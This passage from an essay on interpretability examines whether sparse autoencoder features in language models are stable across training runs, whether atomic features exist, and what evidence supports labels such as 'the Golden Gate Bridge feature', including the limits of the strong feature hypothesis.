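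They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Even so, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

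Some of the unmatched features were still meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72, on an automatic test of whether a description distinguishes text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. But the closest feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of just 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. A label can therefore describe a feature accurately even if a second training run would not have found that feature.

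The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the autoencoders got larger. It was also higher for autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one Templeton and colleagues used than for a newer design that fixes the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a set of features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

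Instability matters for structural labels even when the labelled feature is stable. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same model both find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, with the same direction, but only one also finds features for the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz. The Golden Gate Bridge feature then has different neighbours in the two autoencoders.

A network with random weights would be a useful control, as it was for the alignment maps and the Othello probes. Even an untrained network produces different activations for different words, so an autoencoder might find features in it that researchers could label convincingly. A label can therefore accurately describe the inputs that activate a feature without showing that training gave the network a representation of what those inputs have in common. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a related concern and cite work by Heap and colleagues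 (2025) on features that reflect statistical artifacts.

### Are there atomic features?

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation of the instability. On their theory, a model builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, and a sparse autoencoder of limited size finds the ones most common in its training data. Autoencoders could then differ a great deal even if they all draw on the same atomic features.

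They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the combination. The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree by itself and needs a second word to cancel the reference to the pavement. Once the combinations vary enough, separate words for "tree" and "pavement" take less effort.

Their first theorem assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from some list, and that inputs cover the possible combinations thoroughly. Under some further technical conditions, no other list can rebuild every activation using fewer than K features at a time. A shorter list would need at least 2K features for some inputs. Another list of the same length that also uses at most K features at a time must contain the same features in a different order.

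The theorem assumes that the list exists, so Peng and colleagues tested some of the theory's predictions.

- Features of small autoencoders should reappear in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one they trained, up to 131,072 features.
- Autoencoders trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five sets of training data. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15%.
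- Large autoencoders should contain both broad and narrow features. Across sets of word beginnings, places and species, recovery at every level was best in the two largest sizes.

Some broad features disappeared in autoencoders of intermediate size and returned in larger ones. A feature for words starting with "a", for example, became harder to find as the autoencoder grew and narrower features replaced it, but became easier to find again in the largest autoencoders. Larger autoencoders also separated some topics that smaller ones had combined in one feature. One small autoencoder had a feature that was active on both mathematical transformations and questions about the Transformers toys, while the largest had a separate feature for each.

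These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist, so there may be a stable core of common features and a large, unstable remainder. They also studied embedding models, not models that generate text, and mainly compared autoencoders of different sizes, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders of the same size. Running the same tests on one chat model would be useful.

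Even if atomic features exist, the theorem determines only which directions they are (the vehicles), not what they represent (their contents). It treats two lists of features as the same if they differ only in order, and it would hold whatever names we gave the features.

### A thousand animals or fifty attributes

A model might also use two lists of features at once. Interpretability researchers have discussed an imaginary model with a direction for each of a thousand animals. These directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space, where the dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. The activation for an elephant then represents both a single animal and a combination of fifty attributes.

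Suppose an activation has only two entries, the first for size and the second for furriness, and "bear" is the direction (0.8, 0.6). When the model reads about a bear, its activation is also (0.8, 0.6). We can describe this as 1 × bear, or as 0.8 × size plus 0.6 × furriness. Each description accounts for the whole activation, so adding them together gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual activation.

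Different parts of the model may use different descriptions. A part that recalls facts about bears could use the activation's value along "bear", which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. A part that predicts allergies could use only the furriness value, 0.6. A part that deals with economics might use the size direction, if the model also uses that direction for the size of economies.

A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn features for the animals rather than the attributes. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for "bear" and (0.8 + 0.6)λ = 1.4λ for the two attributes. Peng and colleagues' theorem also favours the animals, because it favours lists that use few features at a time, and here one animal replaces fifty attributes. Neither result depends on which directions the rest of the model uses.

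If researchers then drew a diagram of the model in terms of animals, recalling facts about bears would look simple, but predicting allergies would involve connections to up to a thousand animals. If they drew it in terms of attributes, predicting allergies would look simple, but recalling facts about bears would involve fifty connections. We could rescale the features to include both lists in the autoencoder, using half of each description, but then every part of the diagram would be complicated.

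The attributes are arguably more basic, because in this model an animal is only a combination of attributes. If an elephant and a rabbit had exactly the same attributes, the model would represent them identically. But the direction for an animal is no less real. If part of the model responds to that animal's combination of attributes, we have to mention the combination to explain what that part does. The best response seems to be to ask which directions each part of the model uses, instead of looking for one list of directions for the whole model.

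### Three claims in one label

The phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" could mean that the bridge activates the feature, that the feature makes the model write about the bridge, or that the feature is related to other features as the bridge is related to the things they represent. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | For the Golden Gate Bridge feature | Evidence that would support it |
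|---|---|---|
| What activates it | References to the bridge give it high values | Inputs from its whole range of values, including ones that separate the bridge from similar things |
| What it causes | Raising its value makes the model write about the bridge | Interventions, preferably within the normal range and compared with interventions on similar features |
| Where it stands | It is related to features for monuments, bridges and San Francisco as the bridge is to those things | Relations that match better than under other labels, that recur across training runs, and that the model uses |

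Templeton and colleagues test the first two claims. They also warn against confusing features that may be relevant to safety with the behaviour they are named after, since knowing about lies is different from lying. A feature that is active on stories about liars could be accurately labelled "lying" as a description of its inputs and still have no effect on whether the model lies.

The claim about the feature's place has the least support. Templeton and colleagues also describe a feature for popular tourist attractions, which was active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. This suggests a broader feature that covers the bridge. But a feature for the Eiffel Tower could have the same place under that broader feature, so we can't tell from this relation alone which feature is which. As with Shea's extra place cell, such relations can help only once other features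 have labels.

A single intervention can support two claims. Sakata and colleagues replaced the direction for France with the one for Germany, and the model's answer changed accordingly. This showed that the directions affect the answer and that both have the same role in relation to "Paris". Similar experiments with autoencoder features could test whether a model uses the hierarchy or only the individual features in it.

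### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hope to list every feature of a model and then check the list for anything dangerous. Critics argue that this plan assumes a strong feature hypothesis, namely that a network computes only with directions and that each direction stands for one concept people can understand. They accept the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but doubt that networks represent everything this way.

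The world may not divide into simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it isn't obvious whether a model should have one feature, two, or one for every breed. Adding more features to the autoencoder doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A large enough autoencoder might give each of the nine combinations its own feature and miss the six that the model uses. In the extreme, it could have a separate feature for every example it has seen.

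Some directions may also have a clear function without representing anything outside the network. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. The count depends on how far the computation has got, not on what the text is about, so we couldn't label the counter by looking at the inputs that activate it and would have to understand the computation first.

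A network may also be able to do something without having a feature for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program might choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, with no internal state that represents the reason. Similarly, a system could consistently pursue a goal that none of its features represents. If that goal were dangerous, someone checking the feature labels would miss it, even if every label were accurate.

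This last doubt seems the most serious, at least for the safety proposal, because it means that the absence of a label is weak evidence about what a model will do. It is not evidence against any particular label, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature could still represent the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz defend a more modest way of talking about concepts in models, which doesn't require the strong hypothesis. They think of understanding as grasping how things are connected. If the same feature is active for the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark", for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for the bridge's name in Greek, the model has connected different ways of encountering the same thing, which is one of the main functions of a concept. They accept that many features won't match any human concept, and that models also rely on memorised text and crude shortcuts.

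They ask for three kinds of evidence before we call something a Golden Gate Bridge feature. It must be active when the bridge comes up in many different forms, its highest values must be specific to the bridge, and it must causally affect what the model writes about the bridge. Another of their examples, an "eye" feature, was active on the word in several languages, on the colon in ":)", and on computer code that draws an eye, so "the word 'eye'" is unlikely to be the right label.

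This is a good defence of labels based on what activates a feature and what it causes. It depends much less on relations among features, so it isn't a defence of a purely structural account. It also doesn't rule out some rival labels, since "text that is about to mention the Golden Gate Bridge" could meet the same three conditions in a model that predicts text.

Beckmann and Queloz also say that it must be possible to misapply a concept, and suggest that Claude's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge resembles such a mistake. But the researchers had forced the feature to an extreme value, so the mistake was partly theirs. It would be more convincing if an ordinary photograph of a similar red bridge gave the feature a high value and led Claude to call it the Golden Gate Bridge. To count that as a misapplication, we would also need a reason to think that the feature's function is to pick out the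 Golden Gate Bridge and not red suspension bridges in general. Beckmann and Queloz look for that reason in the model's training, which may have kept the feature because distinguishing the Golden Gate Bridge from other bridges improved the model's predictions. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on text in which the distinction never improves predictions, and checking whether the feature still appears.
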